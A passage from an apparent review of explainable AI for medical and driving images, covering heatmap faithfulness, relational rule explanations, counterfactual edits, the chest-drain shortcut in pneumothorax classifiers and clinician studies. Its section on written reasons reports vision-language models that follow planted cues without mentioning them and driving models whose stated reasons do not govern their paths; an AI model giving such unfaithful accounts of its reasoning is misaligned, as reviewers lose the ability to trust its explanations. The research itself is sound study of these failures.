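Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with radiologists in November 2026, using DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tested 520 findings, excluding support devices. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists reached 88.8%.

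They mainly asked whether heatmaps reveal a model's mistakes. They trained both networks on films from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so the study had many mistakes to test the heatmaps on.

Each heatmap's value is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest takes up. A value of 1 means the attribution is spread evenly over the film. If sensible heatmaps went with correct answers, the value should have been higher for true findings than for false alarms. But for DenseNet-121, the medians were between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the network was right or wrong.

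At the training hospital, the heatmap value scored 0.484 for ranking correct flags above false alarms, and the network's own confidence scored 0.646. Guessing would score 0.5. In Hanoi the heatmap value rose to 0.618 for DenseNet-121, still below confidence at 0.685. Adding the heatmap value to a detector that already used confidence improved the result by at most 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. At the training hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest had accompanied false alarms slightly more often, so the detector had learned to treat them as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi they accompanied correct answers more often. LIME and Shapley-based maps showed a similar change between the two sites.

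Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its heatmap falls on the chest too. The same explanation applies to breathing tubes, because a tube that is too deep also lies inside the chest, next to the same carina as a safe one. However, the researchers summarised each heatmap in only one way, and a more specific measure might have caught more errors.

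### Asking a vision-language model about left and right

Unlike those chest X-ray tests, *CREG* (Tan, Feng and Du, 2026) tested relations, using questions about whether one object in a photograph was left of, right of, above or below another. It tested its main model, Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model from 2024, on 836 questions from three collections.

The method divides the image around the reference object into eight directions and adds up the heatmap's attribution in each, giving more weight to nearby parts. If the question is about a cup to the left of a bottle, the direction with the most attribution should be left of the bottle, towards the cup. The error is the angle between the strongest direction and the true one. Random heatmaps give an error of about 90 degrees.

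The best heatmap methods had average errors of 47 to 61 degrees, depending on the collection. For comparison, the researchers made an artificial heatmap by filling in the box around the cup, without using a model or any relation. Its errors were smaller, at 14 to 33 degrees, so even a low error would not have shown that a model used the relation.

In a more direct test, they kept the photograph the same and calculated the heatmap for a different answer, such as "right" instead of "left". If the heatmap reflected the relation, its direction should have followed the answer. It did so 24.9% of the time, when chance is 25%, and the compasses for opposite answers were almost identical. A reviewer would therefore see nearly the same picture whether the heatmap was for "left" or "right".

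Swapping the two objects' roles in the question did change the heatmaps, moving the strongest direction by 98.5 degrees on average. The heatmaps were therefore sensitive to the question, probably in part because the swap changes which object the question is about. Tan and colleagues also note that the gradients for different answers tend to be similar, which could make the test with "left" and "right" less sensitive.

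They do not conclude that the models lack a sense of direction. The probing results in the previous section support that caution. Some models' activations encoded a truck's lit indicator almost perfectly even when their answers were no better than chance, so a model may hold information that its heatmap leaves out. Newer generations answered more questions correctly, but their heatmaps did not improve in this respect, as the errors on the compass stayed the same or grew.

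The most recent methods are better at finding the part of an image that an answer depends on. *AnswerMap* (2026) cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip separately, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. The value of each cell in the map is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions. The method works on models whose internals are private, such as GPT-6 Sol.

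*AnswerMap* tested its maps by deleting the highest-scoring eighth of the image and asking the question again. With the model Qwen3-VL, this changed 53% of the correct answers to questions about text in photographs. Deleting the area picked out by the model's attention, the internal weights that control how it combines information, changed 19%, and deleting a random area changed 8%. By this test, the maps are considerably more faithful than maps of the model's attention. On a broader set of questions about photographs, deleting the highest-scoring area changed only 22% of the correct answers.

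Multiplying rows by columns can highlight empty areas when two objects matter. If a truck is at the top left and a cyclist at the bottom right, and the model outputs "yes" for every strip that contains either of them, the map also lights up at the empty top right and bottom left. The deletion test has the same limit as in the three-model example. Deleting the cyclist can change the answer whether the model compared the cyclist's position with the truck's or only detected that both were there.

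## Explanations that state relations

Testing whether a model used a relation requires changing that relation. LIME-Aleph, a method by Rabold and colleagues, does this by swapping two patches of an image, then turns the results into a rule that people can read.

### Swapping patches to learn a rule

The method combines LIME, the masking method from the previous section, with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Rabold and colleagues tried it on a network that had learned to recognise pictures in which a green square is left of a blue one. It works as follows:

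1. LIME scores the patches of one picture, and the program keeps the few with the largest weights. Here it kept three, enough for both squares and a piece of background.
2. The program records each patch's colour and the relations between the patches. It has six to choose from: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches, updates any other relations that the swap affects, and runs the network again.
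4. If the network's score for the class is still at least 0.8, the new picture becomes an example of the class. Otherwise it becomes a counterexample. The original picture is the first example.
5. Aleph looks for a rule that covers as many examples as possible while avoiding the counterexamples.

Variations of one picture gave three examples and four counterexamples, and the rule "a green square is left of a blue square" fitted all seven. A second picture led to a rule with the same meaning but different wording. Each rule describes how the network responds to variations of one picture, so it may not hold for very different pictures.

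The method did worse on towers, which had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. Aleph's rule fitted nine of 11 pictures and required only that the cyan square sit directly on another square. A stack with green at the bottom, cyan in the middle and blue on top satisfies that rule but isn't a tower. When the program kept a fourth patch, the rule became "cyan is above blue", which is also too general. The network classified 98.7% of its validation pictures correctly, so it had probably learned more about towers than either rule states.

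Parts of real images are harder to swap because their outlines are irregular. The coloured squares fill equal cells of a grid, so any two can change places, but swapping a window and a door would leave gaps and overlaps. Rabold and colleagues suggest placing a standard shape, such as a circle, over each important part and swapping the shapes.

Swapping also can't test distance, the relation that matters most for a breathing tube. If the tip and the carina change places, their order reverses but the distance between them stays the same. Testing distance requires moving the tip by a few centimetres, and none of the program's six relations could describe the result.

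### Rules built from the network's own features

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which works on photographs because it uses features from inside the network instead of square patches. The last convolutional layer has hundreds of filters, and CoReX treats each one as a possible concept, such as a teapot's spout. To find the filters that mattered, it starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that feed it. A unit that supplied 30% of another unit's input gets 30% of that unit's share.

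CoReX keeps the filters with the largest shares and outlines the area of the image where each one responded. It then records the overlap, distance and direction between these areas. Aleph uses these facts to learn rules that separate the images the network assigned to one class from those it assigned to another. One rule classifies an object as a teapot instead of a vase if a spout is to the right of a handle. This rule covers only teapots that face right, so other teapots need further rules. People can name each filter's concept by looking at the images in which that filter contributed most.

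Finzel and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of images that the rules and the network classify the same way. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100% on images of faces, teapots and vases, and bowel tissue.

The researchers also switched off filters in the network to test whether it relied on the concepts in the rules. One set of images showed faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or shuffled. Switching off 162 less relevant filters left the network's F1 score at 0.992 on the test images. Also switching off the 31 filters used in the rules lowered the score to 0.669.

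That is good evidence that the network used those features, but weaker evidence that it used their arrangement, because switching off a filter removes a feature without moving it. The images provide better evidence about arrangement. Both classes contain the same facial features, so a network that separates them has to use the features' positions, unless it picks up traces left by the shuffling.

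The same test gave a different result for teapots and vases. The rules matched 99.7% of the network's classifications, but the network still classified all the training images correctly with every concept in the rules switched off, so it evidently had other features that were sufficient.

Four bird experts ranked explanations of how a network told similar species apart. They preferred CoReX's combination of highlighted areas and a verbal rule to either one alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for blackbirds (0.18). The experts also ranked official species descriptions highly, although these contain no information about the network. The study therefore shows which explanations experts find useful, but not whether they can recognise an explanation that misrepresents the network.

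### Agreement without the same reasons

Rules like CoReX's form a simpler model that reproduces the network's outputs. This model can agree with the network on almost every image and still use different evidence.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 100 of which show a breathing tube that is too low. One ward's machine prints a tag in the corner, and the tag appears on 95 of the films with low tubes and five of the others. A network that reads only the tag flags those 100 films. A stand-in, offered as an explanation of the network, measures the tube's distance to the carina and flags the 100 films with low tubes. The two disagree on only ten films, five low tubes without a tag and five well-placed tubes with one, so the stand-in's fidelity is 99%. At a hospital whose machines print no tag, the network would miss every low tube, while the stand-in would flag them all.

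CoReX's results for face photographs include two explanations that fit equally well. One rule relied on an artefact at the border of the picture. When Finzel and colleagues barred Aleph from using it, Aleph found other rules that matched the network's classifications just as often, except on one unusual image. The network had not changed, so fidelity could not show which rules described it better. The original rule was still useful because it gave engineers a reason to test whether the border affected the network.

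### Concepts tied to image regions

A classifier doesn't need a stand-in if its explanation is part of the calculation that produces the verdict. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built one that works this way. Existing AI models cut the image into segments, and a trained network scores each segment for a list of named concepts. The score for a class is then

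*ℓ* = Σ *α*ᵢ *g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the support that segment *i* gives to the class and *α*ᵢ is the segment's weight. The weights add up to 1. The explanation consists of the largest terms in this sum and the concepts behind them, such as a bird's beak or wing pattern.

This explanation lists concepts and locations but no relations, because the sum has no term for how two segments are arranged. If one segment contained both the tip of a tube and the carina, the network could use the distance between them, but its effect would be hidden in that segment's score.

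The ranking of segments reflects what the classifier uses. On 3,000 bird photographs, keeping only the highest-ranked segment preserved 90.5% of the predictions, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. The concept names have weaker support. When Eisenberg and colleagues compared them with bird attributes labelled by people, the names scored 18.4 out of 100 and random attributes scored 11.2.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a classification, or whose removal changes it. They erase concepts from the network's activations and run the rest of the network again. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the classification "ship", which suggests that the model may rely on the background. The sets can show that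 several concepts matter together, but they do not represent relations either, because erasing a concept only changes whether it is present. One image can also have hundreds or thousands of such sets.

Adding phrases like "tip above carina" to the list of concepts probably wouldn't solve this. Both methods take the meaning of their concept names from CLIP, whose text encoder was trained to match captions with images. Neau (2026) reports in *RelateAnything* that such encoders give "above" and "below" a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. Neau trained a corrected encoder that separates opposites and used it in a model that names the relation between any two regions of an image. That model describes relations in the scene, which may not be the ones another model used to reach its verdict, but it could supply candidates to test.

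### Making the relation part of the calculation

Some systems calculate the relations between objects explicitly, so the calculation is the explanation. *SimpleMind* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that combines neural networks with a knowledge base. The knowledge base is a set of readable text files that describe the objects in an image and how they should relate. A doctor can read these rules without reading the program's code.

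For breathing tubes, separate networks find the windpipe, the carina and the tube. The knowledge base defines a safe zone inside the windpipe, 3 to 7 cm above the carina. The tube counts as correctly placed if its tip is in the safe zone and its path stays within the windpipe. The display shows the zone and the tip, so a doctor who gets an alert can see, for example, that the tip is below the zone.

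SimpleMind also estimates the carina's position in two ways. One network marks the point directly, and the software derives a second estimate from the lower end of the outlined windpipe, where it branches. If the two estimates don't match, the software reports that it cannot reliably identify the carina. This check is useful because a wrong landmark would otherwise produce a distance that looks normal.

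Choi and colleagues trained the networks on 1,488 films from intensive care and tested the system on 512 others, 285 of which showed a tube. The system detected and outlined tubes accurately in 89% of cases. It gave an alert if it judged a tube to be misplaced or found no tube, and 265 of its 320 alerts (83%) were correct. But many of those alerts must have been for the 227 films without a tube. If all 227 led to correct alerts, only 38 of the other 93 alerts (about 41%) were correct. The system was right on 188 of the 192 films for which it gave no alert.

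The networks that supply the points remain opaque. The rule explains why a tip 2 cm above the carina triggers an alert, but not why a network placed the tip there. The network may have followed a feeding tube instead of the endotracheal tube. The cross-check on the carina catches an error only if the two estimates of its position differ, and networks trained on the same films may make the same mistake.

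An explicit rule can also be wrong for the image it is applied to. Choi and colleagues intend the path check to catch tubes in the gullet, but on a frontal film such a tube may appear to be inside the windpipe. Because the rule is written down, a radiologist can spot this weakness before the system is tested on patients.

### Moving a tube or a pedestrian

When a network doesn't calculate distances explicitly, the most direct test is to move an object in the image and record the output. Rabold and colleagues' swap is a basic version of this test. On a chest X-ray, an engineer could redraw the tube to end 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 mm above the carina and see where the output changes.

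A change in the verdict would still not prove that the network measured the distance to the carina, because lowering the tip also lowers it within the picture. Several different edits can separate the possibilities. Suppose that three simplified networks each judge a tube to be safe on a film with the tip at 50 mm and no tag in the corner:

| Edit to the original film | Network that measures distance to the carina | Network that judges the tip's height in the picture | Network that reads the corner tag |
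|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip 40 mm down | Too low | Too low | Safe |
| Move the whole chest, with the tube, 40 mm down | Safe | Too low | Safe |
| Add the tag | Safe | Safe | Too low |

Each network gives a different set of answers. Real networks may combine these cues, so an engineer would have to repeat the edits on many films and check the scores as well as the final answers.

The results mean little if the network responds to the editing itself. To check for this, the engineer can make a sham edit by removing the tube and redrawing it exactly where it was. If the network's output changes, the edit has left traces that affect it. The edited scene also has to be physically possible. A redrawn breathing tube should follow the windpipe and pass behind or in front of other devices as a real one would. Real films taken before and after staff moved a tube can provide a further check, though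 the patient's posture and lungs may also have changed between them.

A pedestrian who is moved within an image needs the right size, shadow and contact with the ground in the new position. Someone moved from 10 to 20 metres away should appear about half as tall. If a car uses several cameras and lidar, the change has to be made in the data from all of them, or the system will receive conflicting data. A simulator can render the whole scene again, as Theodoridis and colleagues did for their matched traffic images, but then the engineer has to show that the network treats simulated scenes like real ones.

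Engineers also need to know which edits to a scene should change a model's output. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in a traffic scene into three groups. An object is active if the car would have moved differently without it, like a green light at a junction. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step into the road. Anything else is a distractor, such as a car parked out of the way. Moving the pedestrian into the road should change the planned path and moving the parked car along the verge should not, so a model is equally suspect if it changes the path for both edits or for neither.

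*CausalDriveBench* describes changes in words and leaves the images unchanged. A model might receive pictures of a green light and have to plan a path as if it were red. The benchmark compares this path with a reference path generated by AI tools and checks whether it causes a collision or leaves the road. Across 13 models, the average path error was 3.70 metres for the scenes as recorded and 4.46 metres when the question introduced a change ahead. Some models kept almost the same path, while others swerved wildly. Because the images still showed the original scene, these errors may come from trouble combining text with pictures. They don't show how the models would respond to a light that had actually turned red.

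### Written reasons from vision-language models

When a VLM gives a reason such as "the tip is 2 cm above the carina, so the tube is too low", researchers can test whether the model used that reason to reach its answer.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond What They Say* whether models would mention misleading cues in their explanations. They added marks endorsing a wrong answer to 50 pictures of coloured shapes about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The model then chose the endorsed answer for 44 pictures, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only eight of 48 pictures.

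A model may follow a cue even when its explanation mentions it. When the researchers added a misleading text hint to the marks, Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong answer for 49 of the 50 pictures, but only six of the explanations for those answers mentioned neither cue. Most mentioned the text but not the marks. Asking the model to describe its evidence and any cues made its explanations more open but did not improve its answers. On 40 pictures, the number of wrong answers with no cue mentioned fell from six to zero, while the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

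In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested whether medical VLMs use the reasons they write. They changed one detail in a model's reasoning, for example from "left" to "right", and had the model continue as if it had written the changed text. If the reasoning determines the answer, the answer should change to match. The table shows how often it did for two models answering yes-or-no and similar questions about scans and X-rays.

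| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Location | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| Side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasons without changing their meaning altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the effect comes from the changed details. Both models' answers depended much more on whether the text described a finding as present than on the location it gave. The figures for side come from only 29 and 38 questions, but the gap is large. A radiologist therefore can't assume that the side named in such an explanation led to the answer.

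A model might also have ignored the false side because it relied on the image, which would be the better behaviour. That explanation fits poorly with how readily the same models accepted false statements about whether a finding was present. The test also measures only whether written reasons can influence an answer. A model could follow its own text faithfully even when the text misdescribes the image.

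A model given exact positions may still not reason spatially. *S-Chain* (2025) found that when medical VLMs received a region's coordinates as text, they often mentioned the anatomy but gave little attention to the coordinates.

In driving, a model's written reasons seem to influence its actions even less. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) tested driving VLMs that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. A model could therefore write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when its planned path mostly continues the car's current motion.

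Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well the 13 models answered questions about causes in a scene and how far their planned paths were from the real ones. This compares models, so it doesn't show whether a particular explanation matched a particular path. They tested this more directly on one scene by replacing the models' reasons with others that called for contradictory actions. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path stayed the same every time, and OpenREAD's did whenever it received the camera images. Neither model's path in that scene depended on its stated reasons when the images were available, but a single scene can't show how common this is.

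## What explanation failures mean for clinical review

A model can score well in testing, produce sensible heatmaps and still miss the patients who most need help. The best-documented examples are classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let out the air around the lung. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who already have a drain, and a classifier can score well by detecting the drain.

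The chest drain is easier to detect than the pneumothorax because it is a single object with a clear outline. To diagnose a pneumothorax from the lung itself, a reader has to find the lung's faint edge and see that it has come away from the chest wall, which means judging the relation between two structures.

### The chest drain shortcut

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a review of a classifier's mistakes revealed the problem. The classifier was a reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax X-ray in the test set by whether a drain was present.

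The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the classifier performed worse on the patients who most needed an alert.

Data from a Munich hospital show how far a program could get on drains alone. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, collected 3,062 films of patients lying on their backs. Drains appeared on 74.9% of the films with a pneumothorax on one side and on 12.7% of the films with no pneumothorax. A program that flagged every film with a drain and did nothing else would have a sensitivity of 74.9% and a specificity of 87.3%. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the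 two:

(0.749 + 0.873) / 2 ≈ 0.81

CheXNet scored 0.778 on the Munich films. A perfect drain detector would have beaten it without finding a single untreated patient.

Rueckel and colleagues also tested programs developed with the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers. In the hardest comparison, an intermediate version was completely unable to tell pneumothoraces without a drain from normal lungs with one. When only the pneumothoraces had drains, its AUC was 0.856. A program that detected only drains would have had an AUC of 0 in the first comparison and 1 in the second, so this one probably combined the drain with some real signs of disease.

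### Later replications

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained a network on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested it on both CheXpert and NIH films. In both, it performed better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original NIH result.

Vision-language models show the same pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that match chest X-rays with short texts. Five did better on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted score for rare findings. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it may have had no useful performance to lose on X-rays without drains.

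In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on one of these models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap.

| Study | Test films | AUC without drains | AUC with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.767 | 0.847 |
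| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.655 | 0.811 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, intermediate version | Munich | 0.601 | 0.767 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, final version | Munich | 0.831 | 0.892 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH | 0.812 | 0.840 |

The small gap in the last row is weak evidence that MedCLIP avoids the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without pneumothorax by drain. If all the films in a group have a drain, or all lack one, the drain cannot help a model rank them, so a pure drain detector would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. The drain labels for films without pneumothorax also came from another network, which labelled 46% of them as having a drain. When the researchers inspected five of these films, three labelled "no drain" had one.

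A difference between the two groups doesn't prove that a model used the drain either, as Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Patients with drains might, for example, have larger and more obvious collapses. The Munich data make that explanation less likely, because the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of the cases with drains and 41% of those without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence, because its classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax.

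Developers can reduce the problem. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports comparable performance with and without chest tubes for a program that first outlines the lungs and then also examines small patches of the film. For the final Munich version, experts outlined the collapsed area on every training film with a pneumothorax. The difference in AUC between treated and untreated cases fell from 0.17 to 0.06, but the final version also had training films from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for the whole drop.

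### Why the heatmap looks right either way

A chest drain ends in the space where the air has collected, so a classifier's heatmap should colour much the same area on that side of the chest whether it detects the drain or the edge of the collapsed lung. On a coarse Grad-CAM grid, the two can even share a cell.

A radiologist who sees a warm patch over the collapsed lung will probably take it as a sign that the classifier found the collapse. In the earlier ward example, a heatmap highlighting the corner tag would at least look wrong. Here the shortcut and the disease are in the same place, so the radiologist could not spot the problem even from a faithful heatmap. Weng and colleagues illustrate this with a heatmap that covers the shortcut and other parts of the image without singling out the shortcut.

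The researchers propose instead using an image generator to redraw the film without the drain and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. If the score drops sharply even though the lung is still collapsed, that would show that the drain affected the score. The usual checks on edited images apply, and the generator must also leave the lung unchanged.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

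Even when a heatmap marks a shortcut, someone has to notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't know about. They trained networks on images in which only one class had an added hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

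On hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, heatmaps usually marked the tag when the network relied on it. But they also tended to mark the tag when the network did not rely on it, so a marked tag did not prove that the network was using it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no visible outline.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

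| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores were the only explanations that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when those people knew what to look for. This method requires the user to name the suspected cue before testing it.

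The ratings are slightly more favorable to heatmaps than that conclusion. Among people who had no warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap, while the sound model's median was 4 either way. The heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is only unsure about a faulty product may still buy it.

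Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods reveal unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". But even when a method produces different explanations for sound and faulty models, a person who sees only one model may not notice the difference.

### Clinicians with biased predictions

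The largest test with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had a clearer result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

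Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with these six.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The loss was about two points smaller with heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant.

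The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study cannot rule out that heatmaps help somewhat. But even 7.2 points would leave clinicians well below their accuracy without AI.

These heatmaps should also have been easy to question. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, outside the lungs, where pneumonia cannot occur. If clinicians followed a model whose heatmaps highlighted bone, they are unlikely to catch one that relies on a chest drain, because its heatmaps would highlight a plausible area.

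The participants answered an online survey, with no patient at risk and no colleague to ask. They were also not radiologists, who might recognise an odd heatmap more easily. The results are still relevant to how many hospitals would use such software, because ward staff often have to act on an image before a radiologist has reported it.

### When an explanation shows the wrong relation

People may do better when the explanation shows a relation directly. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants judged a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. For each decision, they saw a heatmap on the scene and five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised there. Müller chose the snippets by hand to control how well they matched.

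If the scene showed a person walking on the tracks, a precise explanation showed other people walking on tracks. A generalisation showed people on tracks doing various things. A "wrong action" explanation always showed people standing on tracks, and a "wrong relation" explanation showed people walking, but sometimes beside the tracks or away from them. Irrelevant snippets matched only a surface detail such as blue jeans.

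Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalisations no higher than explanations that consistently misrepresented the action. Müller had expected people to value the generalisations, because an AI that recognises any activity on the tracks has learned what makes the scene dangerous. But participants did rate the AI about 23 points lower when it got the relation to the tracks wrong.

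That is encouraging for systems that display relations, because it suggests that a doctor who sees "tip 5 cm above the carina" beside a film where the tip is plainly in the right lung would object. A heatmap couldn't prompt the same objection because it doesn't show a distance.

Participants were fairly lenient towards an AI that was right for the wrong reason. When they agreed with it that a scene was dangerous, they still gave it an average rating of 65.9 if its explanation showed the wrong relation. This leniency is a weakness in clinical review because a model that relies on a shortcut is also right for the wrong reason on most films. Most participants came from a university's volunteer pool and had no responsibility for railway safety, so professionals might be stricter.

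### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is mixed, and much of it is weak. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

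Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ to change the model's answer, did better than both heatmaps on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not clinicians, and higher trust is useful only if the model is reliable.

Two studies report clearer benefits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology reports online as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. The experiment was randomised, but the participants were lay people reading text, with no images to check the AI against.

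In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps, and they read about 25% faster. However, they read the same 912 images twice, always without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from having seen the images before. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's finding, because a warm patch also shows where the model detected a possible abnormality.

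Radiologists often like heatmaps. In interviews published in November 2026 as *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist said that seeing which areas the AI had flagged as suspicious "helps boost my confidence". Another wanted the system to explain how it reached its answer, which a heatmap doesn't do. Extra confidence helps when the model is right but is hazardous when it is wrong, and interviews cannot show which happens more often.

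### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that a heatmap shows where in an image a model responded but not what it responded to, and readers tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, AI products should earn trust in a similar way, through "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*).

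The experiments above support the negative half of this argument. Heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, and Saporta and colleagues' benchmark showed that they mark the right place less reliably than radiologists do. Explanations may also make bad advice more persuasive, a risk that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

The chest drain example shows that validation can miss a shortcut. The model achieved an AUC of 0.87 on the standard NIH test set, which did not reveal its reliance on drains. Validation at another hospital could have missed it too, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. The shortcut became visible only after a radiologist separated the test films with drains from those without, and this kind of check requires someone to suspect the cue first.

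Defenders of explanations argue that they help developers find misleading cues. A developer who looks at hundreds of heatmaps may notice that a model responds to text or to the edge of the film, as Park and colleagues did with their feeding-tube classifier, and can then test the suspicion properly. Adebayo and colleagues' results support this use for visible cues if the developer looks at images that contain the cue and treats the heatmap as a reason to investigate. It works less well for cues that are hard to separate from the disease, such as a drain.

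Reviewers can also find leads without explanations. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain by reviewing errors, and they also tried an automatic method that grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's activations. In the group with the most errors, 17% of films had drains, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest, so a reviewer comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method separated the important groups poorly on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

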